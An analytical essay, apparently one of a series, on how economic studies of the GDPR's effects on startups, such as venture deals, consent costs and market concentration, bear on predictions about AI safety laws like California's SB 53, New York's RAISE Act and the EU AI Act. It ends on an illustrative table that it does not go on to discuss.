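# What the measured effects of the GDPR on startups imply for AI safety rules

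## The GDPR, AI safety rules and three predictions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, passed in April 2016 and enforced since 25 May 2018. It applies to nearly every organisation that handles information about people in Europe, wherever the organisation is based. Dozens of other countries have since passed their own privacy laws. Economists have studied the GDPR more closely than any other digital regulation, mostly with data that end between 2019 and 2021. Much of their work examines how much venture capital startups raised after enforcement began, how many apps they released and how many startups closed.

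Opponents of AI regulation often cite this research. An AI safety rule is a legal duty meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents or passing tests before release. California and New York have passed such rules, the EU has a wider set in its AI Act, and several bills are before the US Congress. Critics predict from the GDPR's record that AI safety rules would protect the leading labs (the few companies that train the most capable AI models), slow the spread of AI, and move development abroad. How much we can learn about AI from that record depends first on what each kind of law requires companies to do.

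### What the GDPR requires of a small firm

The GDPR applies to a ten-person company with a shopping app much as it applies to Amazon. Johnson (2023) explains in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the economic literature, that personal data means all data relating to a person, including online identifiers without a name, and that "processing" includes collecting, storing, analysing and sharing. A shopping app does all of these things from its first day.

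The company needs a legal basis for each use of data. The law lists six, and three matter to most firms: a contract, the firm's "legitimate interest", and consent. The company may use a customer's address to deliver a parcel because the contract of sale requires it. If it relies on legitimate interest, it must weigh that interest against the customer's privacy and document the result. Consent must be an active choice, so a pre-ticked box does not count. It must also cover a specific purpose and be as easy to withdraw as to give, and the company must keep a record of it. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, compare this standard with consent to medical treatment and think it rules out consent as a basis in many contexts.

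The company must also honour customers' rights to see, correct or delete their data, to take it to a competitor, and to object to processing, including decisions that a machine makes about them. It has to tell customers why it holds their data and who else receives it. It must write an impact assessment for riskier processing, and some firms must appoint a data protection officer. After a data breach, the company has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

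Some of the GDPR's burden reaches startups through other businesses. A firm that hands personal data to a supplier must vet the supplier and bind it by contract, so a startup selling software to a bank has to meet the bank's GDPR terms long before any regulator contacts it. Hoofnagle and colleagues observe that suppliers tend to see this as coercion by their business partners more than by the state.

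The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and half that for lesser infractions. The fixed sum is therefore the maximum for any firm with revenue below €500 million. If our company has revenue of €2 million, 4% is only €80,000, but it could be fined up to €20 million, or ten years' revenue. Regulators have seldom fined small firms anywhere near these limits. Johnson cites a public tracker that listed 1,279 fines by September 2022, worth about €2 billion in total. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest were all against Amazon, Meta and Google. For the typical startup, the main burden was probably lawyers' time, engineering work and data it could no longer use, while a large fine was a remote but frightening possibility.

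The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already contained many of the GDPR's requirements, but fines under it were low and few companies complied. A study of what changed when the GDPR took effect in May 2018 therefore partly measures the effect of companies starting to comply with rules that already existed.

The firms in those studies faced the GDPR in its original form, and most of that text still stands. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus. Under one proposed change, information would count as personal data only if its current holder can identify the person (Jones Day, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2025). The package would also simplify impact assessments and breach reports (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).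 White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they had chosen to keep the existing definition of personal data and still had to negotiate with the Parliament. Those negotiations may take a while, because two weeks earlier Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the Parliament's camps as far from agreement.

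### Disclosure, broad-duty and approval rules

AI laws differ so much that a startup could spend months complying with one and never notice another. It helps to sort them by what they require and whom they cover.

A disclosure rule requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53 was the first such state law in the US. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and it was due to take effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. These developers must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent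 danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53 sets no standard that the plan must meet. Developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Before passing the bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a developer just over the threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with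 about 4% under the GDPR.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sets out the final text in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The compute and revenue thresholds match California's. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the large developers pay its running costs. Fines start at $1 million and rise to as much as $3 million for repeat violations. (Accounts from 2025 give $10 million and $30 million, the figures before the amendment.) A company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model has no duties under the Act.

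Illinois has gone beyond disclosure by approving a bill, SB 315, that requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The bill requires more than California or New York does, but it does not require developers to get a licence.

A broad-duty rule places compliance duties on many firms that build or use AI, whatever their size. The main example is the part of the EU AI Act on high-risk systems. It covers AI used in areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A five-person startup that sells software for ranking job applicants falls under it, even if it has never trained a large model. The startup will need technical documentation,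 a quality management system and an assessment of whether its software complies with the law. The GDPR also counts as a broad-duty rule.

Most of these high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU split off the AI part of the Digital Omnibus and passed it first, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Small and mid-sized firms get simpler documentation, lighter quality management and lower penalties, although White & Case notes that many of the substantive requirements remain. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the regulation also made one change to data protection ahead of the wider GDPR reform, by extending the legal basis for processing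 personal data to detect bias. The delay makes predictions about AI rules harder to test, because the European law that most resembles the GDPR will produce no compliance data for at least another year.

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model exceeds 10^25 operations, or the EU's AI Office designates it as posing systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack. Like a disclosure rule, this upper tier aims at a few large developers and does not require permission to release a model. It goes further than SB 53 because developers must reduce the risks they find,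 and its threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's.

Under an approval rule, a developer may release a model only after a government has tested or cleared it. The clearest American example is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill that would require such approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does; over the summer, the government had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. China's rules on generative AI also come close to an approval rule. They require security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, but they are at least as much about controlling content as about preventing catastrophe.

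Two other federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original cosponsors, has since proposed a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues rank as the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, so even the mildest somewhat resembles the approval rule. None would override stronger state laws. Their prospects are uncertain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety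 bills that month, while AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

### The three predictions

The findings behind all three predictions are in Johnson's review of the GDPR literature. Johnson reports that studies found greater harm to smaller firms than to large ones, and a more concentrated market among companies that supply websites with data services. Venture funding for EU technology firms fell, and foreign investors pulled back more than local ones. Fewer firms entered markets and more left. Johnson is writing about privacy law, however, and others apply the findings to AI.

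US Vice President JD Vance cited the GDPR when he argued against heavy AI regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that it left smaller firms to choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some had simply blocked European users. He also warned that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and that safety rules requested by an established company may be for that company's benefit. His speech covers two of the three predictions, that safety rules will protect the leading labs and that they will slow the spread of AI. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness is relevant to the third, that companies will move abroad. It lists the GDPR and the AI Act among the burdens on young technology firms, and reports that nearly 30% of the billion-dollar startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their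 headquarters abroad. Most of those years came before the GDPR, so the departures can't be attributed to it without further evidence.

The predictions are hard to test because they are stated loosely. For example, almost any rise in a big company's market share could be taken as proof of the first. Each prediction needs to be more precise and to include a comparison with what would have happened without the rule.

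The claim about protection is that an AI safety rule will leave the leading labs with a larger share of the AI market than they would otherwise have. Evidence for it would be challengers that stop training large models, sell themselves or fail to raise money once a rule applies to them, while similar challengers it does not cover carry on. Evidence against it would be the labs' share growing no faster under the rule than elsewhere, or challengers gaining market share while the duties fall only on the largest firms. A rising share alone is weak evidence, since the cost of computing power could produce the same result without any law. A rule could also protect the labs indirectly, by raising costs for startups it does not cover. Brookings reports that some venture investors told policymakers SB 53 could do this, because customers and funders may come to expect the same paperwork from everyone.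 Higher legal bills at exempt startups would support this indirect version, and the GDPR's supplier contracts make it plausible.

Slower spread means that people and businesses will get AI systems later, or use them less, than they would have without the rule. Evidence for this prediction would include later release dates in places with the rule, features that companies withhold there, and slower adoption in regulated uses such as hiring than in unregulated uses in the same country. Simultaneous releases and equal growth in adoption across those uses would be evidence against it. However, an approval rule is meant to cause some delay, and it has worked if a government holds back a model that could help someone build a weapon. Slower spread is an objection to the rule only where it affects safe models and uses.

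Another prediction is that development will move abroad, meaning that more labs will put their training, research staff or headquarters outside the rule's territory, or that investors will fund more labs elsewhere. If a lab relocated after a rule passed and cited the rule as the reason, that would be suggestive. A shift in where new labs start, beyond the existing trend, would be better evidence. Steady investment and hiring under the rule would count against the prediction. So would extraterritorial reach, where a rule also applies to foreign firms that serve customers in the territory. The RAISE Act applies to large models that developers make available in New York, so a lab that moved to Texas and kept its New York customers would still have to comply.

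Some of the predictions could be right even if others are wrong, and two of them make each other less likely, because a lab that gains market power from a rule has less reason to leave.

### How economists measure the effect of a law

Nobody can observe a Europe without the GDPR, so economists look for a stand-in. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change over the same period in an unregulated control group. Suppose two regions each see 100 startup funding deals a year, and one of them then adopts a privacy law. (The numbers are invented.)

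| | Deals before | Deals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the law | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Region without the law | 100 | 110 | +10 |

Deals fell by 10 in the region with the law and rose by 10 in the control region. Without the law, the first region would presumably have grown too, from 100 to 110, so the estimated effect is −10 − (+10) = −20, twice the loss shown by a simple before-and-after comparison. This estimate assumes that the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the law, and that the law did not affect the control region.

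The second assumption is doubtful for the GDPR. A Canadian shop that delivers to the EU has to obey the law, and many international firms applied their new privacy practices worldwide because one system was cheaper to run than two. Investors also move money between regions. Economists call a law's effect on the supposedly unaffected group a spillover. It can bias the estimate in either direction, and the same table is consistent with both. If investors moved 4 of the control region's 110 deals there to escape the law, that region would have had 106 without it, so the true loss in the regulated region is 16 and the estimate of 20 is too high. If the law instead deterred 4 deals in the control region, because startups there also had European customers, that region would otherwise have had 114, so the true loss is 24 and the estimate is too low.

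The parallel-trends assumption is vulnerable because the GDPR took effect across the whole EU on the same day. Any other shock after May 2018 that hit Europe but not the control countries would look like an effect of the law. The start date is also debatable, since some firms began preparing in 2016 and others complied late. To avoid relying on foreign control groups, some researchers compare the same websites' figures with those from a year earlier, while others compare industries that depend heavily on European sales, or on data, with industries that do not. These designs avoid some spillovers but require their own assumptions, such as that seasonal patterns are similar from one year to the next.

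A second difficulty is that what happened in practice differed greatly from what the GDPR required. In a 2018 survey that Johnson cites, most firms said they were not yet compliant when enforcement began. The European Commission conceded in 2019 that weak enforcement had kept the GDPR from reaching its potential. Regulators complained for years about online advertising, yet they issued no fines to that industry until the end of 2020. A small or short-lived measured effect may therefore mean that the GDPR is cheap to obey or that few firms obeyed it, and these explanations have opposite implications for a law that a government intends to enforce. A large effect is also ambiguous, because frightened firms may have done more than the law required.

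Finally, the GDPR removes some of the data that researchers would use to study it. Suppose a website's analytics software records all of its 1,000 daily visitors. After the law takes effect, the site asks for consent and 100 visitors refuse. The software now records 900, and a researcher who has only those records sees a 10% fall in traffic that never happened. A real fall and a recording gap can also occur together. Visitors who agree to tracking also differ from those who refuse. On travel websites, researchers found that consenting users had longer search histories. Researchers can avoid these problems by using company accounts or investment records, which contain no personal data and which the GDPR should leave intact. In a study of web analytics, Samuel Goldberg and co-authors instead calculated the largest and smallest share of the recorded fall that missing consent could explain, and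 reported a range for the real loss.

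## Why a compliance rule can favour large firms

If startups lost ground after the GDPR, the main possible causes are fixed costs, consent requirements, cautious business customers, the loss of outside data, and nervous investors, all of which can operate at once. An AI safety rule could share some of these causes and lack others. SB 53, for instance, does not require anyone's consent. Economists therefore still need to know which causes mattered. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, found that no research had systematically tested which of them did most to hold back innovation. Each should have different measurable effects, though, and some features of a rule favour small firms.

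### Fixed costs and size exemptions

A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the size of the firm. For example, a lawyer needs about as long to write a privacy policy for a thousand customers as for a million. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule has a fixed cost of $200,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $2 million, and 0.01% for a firm with $2 billion. If the rule also has a cost equal to 1% of revenue, such as the cost of answering customers' requests for their data, the totals rise to 11% and 1.01%. If firms with revenue below $5 million are exempt, the smaller firm pays nothing and the larger firm still pays 1.01%.

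| Annual revenue | Fixed cost only | Fixed cost plus 1% of revenue | Both costs, with an exemption below $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| $10 million | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| $2 billion | 0.01% | 1.01% | 1.01% |

With the proportional cost included, the smallest firm's share is about 11 times the largest firm's, down from 1,000 times. Smaller firms still bear a larger share, because the proportional cost adds the same percentage to every firm. The exemption reverses this order for firms below $5 million. The heaviest relative burden in the table now falls on the $10 million firm, and a firm that grows past $5 million suddenly owes $250,000 a year, which gives it a reason to stay small.

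The reversal can also fail, because exempt firms may still have some costs, even if only for a lawyer to confirm that they are exempt. If the rule has only the fixed cost, the largest firm pays 0.01% of its revenue. The same share of the $2 million firm's revenue is $200, so if that firm is exempt but spends $300 on the rule, it still bears the higher relative burden. If the rule also has the 1% cost, the exempt firm could spend up to $20,200 before its relative burden exceeded the largest firm's. Relative burden is only a rough guide to competitive harm, since a $300 expense would not put a firm of this size out of business.

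If fixed costs explain the GDPR's effects, profit margins should have fallen more at small firms than at large ones in the same industry, including small firms that never bought data or relied on consent.

### Which projects a cost stops

A founder enters a market if the expected operating profit, π, exceeds the fixed cost of starting, F. A rule with a fixed compliance cost, C, changes the condition from π > F to π > F + C. It therefore stops only the projects whose expected profit lies between F and F + C.

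If F is $1 million and C is $200,000, a startup subject to the rule enters only if it expects an operating profit above $1.2 million. Consider two markets that 50 startups would each enter without the rule. In the first, all 50 expect $3 million, so all 50 still enter. In the second, 30 expect $3 million and 20 expect $1.1 million. Those 20 stay out, so the same rule reduces entry by 40%. A fall in entry measured in one industry is therefore a poor guide to another unless both have similar numbers of projects near break-even. App stores are probably more like the second market, because many of their products barely cover their costs.

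A count of missing startups can also exaggerate the loss. The 20 that stayed out expected profits of only $100,000 each, or $2 million together, while the other 30 together expected $60 million before the rule. Entry fell by 40%, but the missing startups accounted for only about 3% of expected profit. But founders are poor at predicting which products will succeed, so some of the 20 could have been hits, and users may get far more from a product than its maker earns.

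### Consent

Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, showed before the GDPR existed how a consent law could protect a large firm. In the simplest version of their model, from a 2011 draft, a general news site covers every topic fairly well. A specialist site, for celebrity news say, is deciding whether to enter. It would cover only a fraction s of the topics, but at a higher quality, q<sub>H</sub> instead of q<sub>L</sub>. Both sites earn their money from advertising, which pays p<sub>T</sub> per unit of users' interest if the site can use their data and a lower p<sub>U</sub> if it can't. Under the law, each request for consent takes the user time and trouble, d, which is the same for both sites. Users don't otherwise mind how a site uses their data.

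A reader of the general site gains s(q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) by adding the specialist. If consenting is more trouble than that, the specialist can keep its readers only by not asking, and has to make do with untargeted advertising. So the law keeps it out of the market when both of these hold:

d > s(q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)

s·p<sub>U</sub> < F < s·p<sub>T</sub>

To put invented numbers on this, suppose the specialist would cover a fifth of the topics. The general site is worth 100 to a reader, adding the specialist is worth another 10, and consenting costs 15. Readers will consent to the general site but not to the specialist. If targeted advertising across all topics brings in $10 million and untargeted advertising half that, the specialist would earn $2 million with its readers' data and $1 million without. With an entry cost of $1.5 million, it enters if there is no law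 and stays out if there is one. The general site then earns $10 million instead of $8 million. (Halving the revenue is not far-fetched. Johnson cites research in which advertisers paid about twice as much when they could recognise a user across sites.)

The general site has an advantage because a single consent covers everything it offers. This advantage doesn't depend on trust, although Campbell and colleagues note that greater trust in large firms could strengthen the effect. The effect would be weaker if specialists charged for their products, because they could cut their prices to make up for the trouble of consenting, and some entrants would survive. A free site can't do this. Simpler, standardised consent forms would also help, and the barrier would disappear if users could consent once for all sites. Consent can hurt the general site too, if d is so high that its readers also refuse.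 The published version also assumes that unregulated data use harms consumers, so the law has benefits to weigh against the loss of the specialist. The model shows that a consent rule can protect a broad incumbent, but finding out whether the GDPR did so requires data.

A consent rule could also favour large firms if users consent more readily to firms they know. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested this in *Designing Consent* with 563 people in the US, who installed a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen consent banners. With a neutral banner, participants accepted all cookies on 65% of the sites that the researchers asked them to visit. Acceptance was 3 percentage points higher on sites they had heard of, and another 7 points higher on sites they normally visited. Hiding the "reject" button did not widen the gap. The researchers could not randomise familiarity, so the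 10 points may partly reflect people's habit of visiting sites they already trust. Even if familiarity caused the whole gap, a newcomer would still get most of the consents that a familiar site gets.

If consent were the main cause, concentration should have risen most in markets where firms must ask for it. Johnson reports no evidence that consent drove the rise in concentration among websites' technology suppliers. But sites rarely displayed the list of suppliers prominently, so users had little chance to react to an unfamiliar name.

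### Cautious customers and outside data

Businesses may turn away from small suppliers even if consumers don't. The GDPR requires businesses to check their suppliers, and a check costs about as much for a small contract as for a large one. If it costs $10,000, that adds 10% to a $100,000 contract and 1% to a $1 million contract. The cheapest response is to use fewer, larger suppliers. But large suppliers may also have better products, as Johnson and Shriver note in *Data minimization & concentration*, so their gains after a law could have either cause. More telling evidence comes from Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), who found in *Privacy & market concentration* that in the week after enforcement began, the websites with the most to lose from a fine cut back on suppliers the most, and cut small suppliers first.

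The loss of outside data is central to Gal and Aviv's legal and economic analysis, *The Competitive Effects of the GDPR* (2020). An established shop or search engine learns from its own customers. A new firm has few customers, so it may need to buy or borrow data, and the GDPR discourages both parties from making the deal. Gal (2021), in *Do our Privacy Laws Strengthen the Already Strong?*, explains that a firm that shares data remains responsible for monitoring how the recipient uses it. The recipient also risks mixing unlawfully collected data into its own. The whole dataset may then become non-compliant, and an algorithm that has already learned from it can't easily unlearn it. Large firms that collect all their data themselves avoid these problems. Gal and Aviv add that the restrictions also do harm unrelated to market power, because nobody gains the knowledge that combining datasets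 would have produced.

Consent makes the difference larger. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that asked its existing customers for consent again because of the GDPR. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with third parties. A firm that relied on such a company for customer data would have received almost none.

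Researchers can separate this mechanism from fixed costs by comparing firms of the same size. Startups that buy data should suffer more than equally small startups that collect their own, and a large firm without its own data should suffer too. Some support comes from California, where voice-AI firms with large in-house data stores pulled ahead after the state's privacy law restricted data trading.

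### Nervous investors

Uncertainty about what a rule will cost can hurt a startup more than the average cost does. Two rules might each cost startups $200,000 on average, but one costs every startup exactly that, while the other costs one in ten $2 million and the rest nothing. A startup with $1 million in the bank survives the first rule but has a 10% chance of being ruined by the second, in which case its investors lose the whole company. A large firm can pay either bill out of its profits. Martin and von Grafenstein note that young firms also depend on venture investors for advice and contacts. If the risk deters investors, these firms lose that help as well as the money.

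Investors also worry about selling their companies. Gal cites a 2018 survey in which 58% of mergers and acquisitions professionals had worked on at least one deal that fell through over GDPR concerns. The figure doesn't measure how many deals failed.

If uncertainty is the problem, funding should fall before firms have to pay for compliance and recover as regulators clarify the law. Investors who know the regulators least should cut back the most. The sharper pullback by foreign investors after the GDPR fits this explanation, but a boom in the United States that gave American investors better opportunities at home could also explain it.

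### What works in small firms' favour

An exemption can save small firms the cost of compliance and also give them an advantage over large competitors. If those competitors raise their prices to cover the cost, an exempt firm can undercut them or charge the same and keep the difference. We would then see exempt firms gain customers from firms just above the size limit. This advantage shrinks if business customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier, exempt or not, as banks do with their software suppliers under the GDPR.

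Fines that rise with revenue can also weigh more on large firms. The deterrent is roughly the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting one. A maximum of 4% of revenue would be the same relative threat to every firm if all were equally likely to be fined, but regulators have imposed their biggest fines on the biggest companies, including €1.2 billion on Meta in May 2023. Because the GDPR counts worldwide revenue, the threat is greatest for multinationals with little business in Europe, relative to their European sales. A company with revenue of €2 billion, of which €20 million comes from the EU, could face a fine of €80 million, or four years of European sales. Johnson reports that foreign websites with few EU users cut back on suppliers more than sites that mainly served Europeans. However, the GDPR's alternative maximum of €20 million weighs more on small firms, relative to their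 revenue.

Certification could help new firms that customers don't know. Customers can't see how a supplier handles data, so they rely on its reputation, which a new firm doesn't have. A certificate from a credible auditor could take the place of that reputation and save money. If 20 customers would each spend $5,000 checking a startup, one $30,000 audit replaces $100,000 of checks. (These figures are invented too.) Audit fees are themselves a fixed cost, so certification only helps if it replaces the separate checks. If it does, small suppliers should start to win contracts soon after they get certified. Gal and Aviv recommend certification, and the GDPR already provides for it and requires regulators to consider small firms' needs. But according to Martin and von Grafenstein, regulators made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone has used them.

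The GDPR might have made people more willing to try unknown firms, even without certificates, because every firm has to follow the same rules. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical paper on whether the GDPR had increased trust, and it found no increase. The right to take one's data to a competitor should also help entrants, but few people use it.

The most optimistic argument is the Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter. It holds that environmental rules can prompt firms to adopt new processes and technologies that eventually make them more competitive. One objection is that firms would adopt profitable improvements without being forced, but supporters can answer that organisations put off disruptive changes until they face a legal deadline. Cao and Kretschmer argued in 2025 that this happened at large American financial companies. Those with more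 European business, and so more exposure to the GDPR, later invested more in AI, perhaps because the law had made them organise their data. The sample had only 11 companies, all of them rich, so even if Cao and Kretschmer are right, the benefit may go mainly to large firms.

To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would need to find that regulated firms outperformed similar unregulated ones some years later, not just that they released more new products. German firms' sales of modestly improved products rose slightly after the GDPR, in 2019 and 2020 data. This resembles a Porter effect, but Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that many of these firms had only altered existing products to comply with the law, and that customers would not pay extra for the changes.

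The GDPR created business for one group of new firms, sellers of compliance software. Johnson cites a count of 368 privacy technology vendors in 2023, almost eight times as many as in 2017. But American companies came to dominate the market. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to North American demand, which the GDPR helped create, and to the difficulty of growing in Europe, where the market was fragmented and the technology and venture capital sectors were weak.

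## Venture investment after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) estimates that the GDPR cut the number of European venture deals by about a quarter. This is the best-known estimate of the regulation's effect on startups. The same economists, with changing co-authors, have also studied which investors pulled back. Every version of their work finds a decline, but its size depends heavily on the sample and the comparison.

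### The 26% estimate

In a venture deal, or funding round, a startup raises money from investors, usually in exchange for shares. Jia and colleagues collected data on deals from January 2014 to April 2019 from the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert. They counted the deals each month and used difference-in-differences to compare EU ventures with American ones, and then with ventures in the rest of the world. They also separated the two years between the GDPR's passage and its enforcement from the year after enforcement began.

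INFORMS, the journal's publisher, summarises the results in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). After enforcement began, the number of monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States and by a similar amount relative to the rest of the world, with larger drops for some kinds of venture. If American deals had held steady, an EU country with 100 deals a month would have dropped to 74.

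| EU ventures or deals | Fall in monthly deals relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All | 26.1% |
| Ventures up to three years old | 30.3% |
| More data-related ventures | about 31% |
| Early-stage deals | 34% |

Ventures that sell to consumers also lost more deals than those that sell to businesses. The gaps in the table are modest, but we would expect roughly this pattern from a privacy law, since consumer and data-related ventures handle the most personal data.

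Deals for consumer ventures had already fallen significantly after the EU passed the law in 2016, while deals for business ventures fell only once enforcement began. Investors in consumer startups may have anticipated enforcement, because money invested in 2017 takes years to pay off. But European consumer startups could have been falling behind for some other reason. Across all ventures, the decline was largest in the first six months of enforcement, and part of it lasted through the next six months.

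Jia and colleagues think that compliance costs, uncertainty and the way large platforms responded to the GDPR all deterred investors. Many startups depend on Google, Facebook, Apple or Shopify for customers, advertising or software. Those companies didn't announce how they would comply until around May 2018, and some kept revising their policies afterwards. Facebook told businesses that each was responsible for its own compliance. An investor considering an app company that spring couldn't easily tell what the app would be allowed to do by the autumn.

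### From the 2018 draft to the published study

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) was the first version of the study and appeared six months after enforcement began. It used only Crunchbase data, covering 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. The number of weekly EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%.

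Four months of data after enforcement is very little, and those months fell in summer. If European deal-making slows more than American deal-making in August, a seasonal lull could look like an effect of the law. The team also assembled the dataset on 1 October 2018, a day after the sample ended. If small European deals take longer than American ones to reach Crunchbase, the data for the latest months would show a European decline that would disappear as later entries were added. The estimate also depends on the choice of statistical model, since the main model gave the 17.6% decline and an alternative gave 9%.

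The published study addresses much of this by using more than four years of data before enforcement and almost a full year after it, as well as a second database and a second comparison group. The estimated fall in deals then grew from 17.6% to 26.1%, so the short sample had not caused the decline. The finding about young firms is less stable. In the draft, deals fell by 19% for ventures up to three years old and by 30% for those over nine, with no clear change in between.

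Advocates have tended to quote the numbers in their most dramatic form. In *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018), the Washington technology think tank ITIF took the draft to show that investment fell by more than 50%. ITIF seems to have combined the declines in the number and size of deals, since 82.4% of the deals at 60.4% of the size leaves just under 50% of the money. That calculation doesn't work because the 39.6% decline in size is for a typical deal, and a few huge rounds make up most of the money. The average EU deal in the draft was about $22 million, while the median was $1.42 million. When Jia and colleagues estimated the percentage change in total dollars directly, they found a fall of 26.5%.

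ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) presents the published 26% figure as a fall in venture investment since the law was enacted. The figure is for the number of deals, not the amount invested, and covers roughly the first year of enforcement.

### American investors pulled back further

*GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) measures how the GDPR's effect varied with investors' distance from the startup, using data from January 2014 to June 2019. It groups deals by the location of the lead investor, who usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking. EU deals fell by 12.1% when the lead investor came from the startup's own country, 15.8% when the investor came from another EU country, and 22.2% when the investor came from outside the EU.

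Jia, Jin and colleagues returned to the question with data to the end of 2019. The June 2025 draft of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the control group, and the money in them by 13.2%. The number of deals led by EU investors fell by 13.0% and the money by 4.5%, but both estimates are statistically weak. The paper puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year, based on a 10% fall in the money raised in deals with any American participant. The 10% estimate is only weakly significant.

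Some American investors stayed in Europe but let European investors, who could handle the legal checks, lead the rounds. The number of these joint rounds rose by about 10%. The average distance between EU startups and their lead investors fell by 14%.

The effect also faded. For deals involving American investors, the decline reached 26% during the first ten months but was about 15% by the end of 2019. This partial recovery suggests that uncertainty caused much of the decline, since a fixed compliance cost would not have shrunk so quickly. The larger decline among American investors also fits that explanation. If it is right, a government could avoid some of the damage from a new rule by settling the details before the rule takes effect.

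The transatlantic results also raise doubt about the 26% estimate for all deals. In the June 2025 draft, American-led and European-led deals both fell by less than that, and the two declines average about 15% when weighted by how common each kind of deal was. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap. The later sample excludes banks, governments and universities as investors and runs eight months longer, into a period when the effect was weaker. Still, 26% looks like the high end of what this team's data support.

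The dollar figures are less reliable than the deal counts. In the 2019 paper, the amount raised in a typical foreign-led deal fell by 42%. In the June 2025 draft, the number of American-led deals fell by a larger percentage than the total invested in them, which implies that the average deal grew by about 9%. Both could be true if typical deals shrank while the largest did not, but neither is reliable enough to support a policy argument. The two papers also report the same number of deals, 97,717, although the later one covers six more months, so one of them presumably describes its data incorrectly.

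### Comparing industries as well as continents

The main weakness of all these estimates is that Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides the GDPR. A revised version of the transatlantic paper tries to fix this. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compare industries that are more and less exposed to data rules, in both Europe and the US, before and after the GDPR. Economists call this a triple difference. With invented numbers, it works like this:

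| | Deals before | Deals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, exposed industries | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| US, exposed industries | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| Europe, less exposed industries | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| US, less exposed industries | 100 | 110 | +10 |

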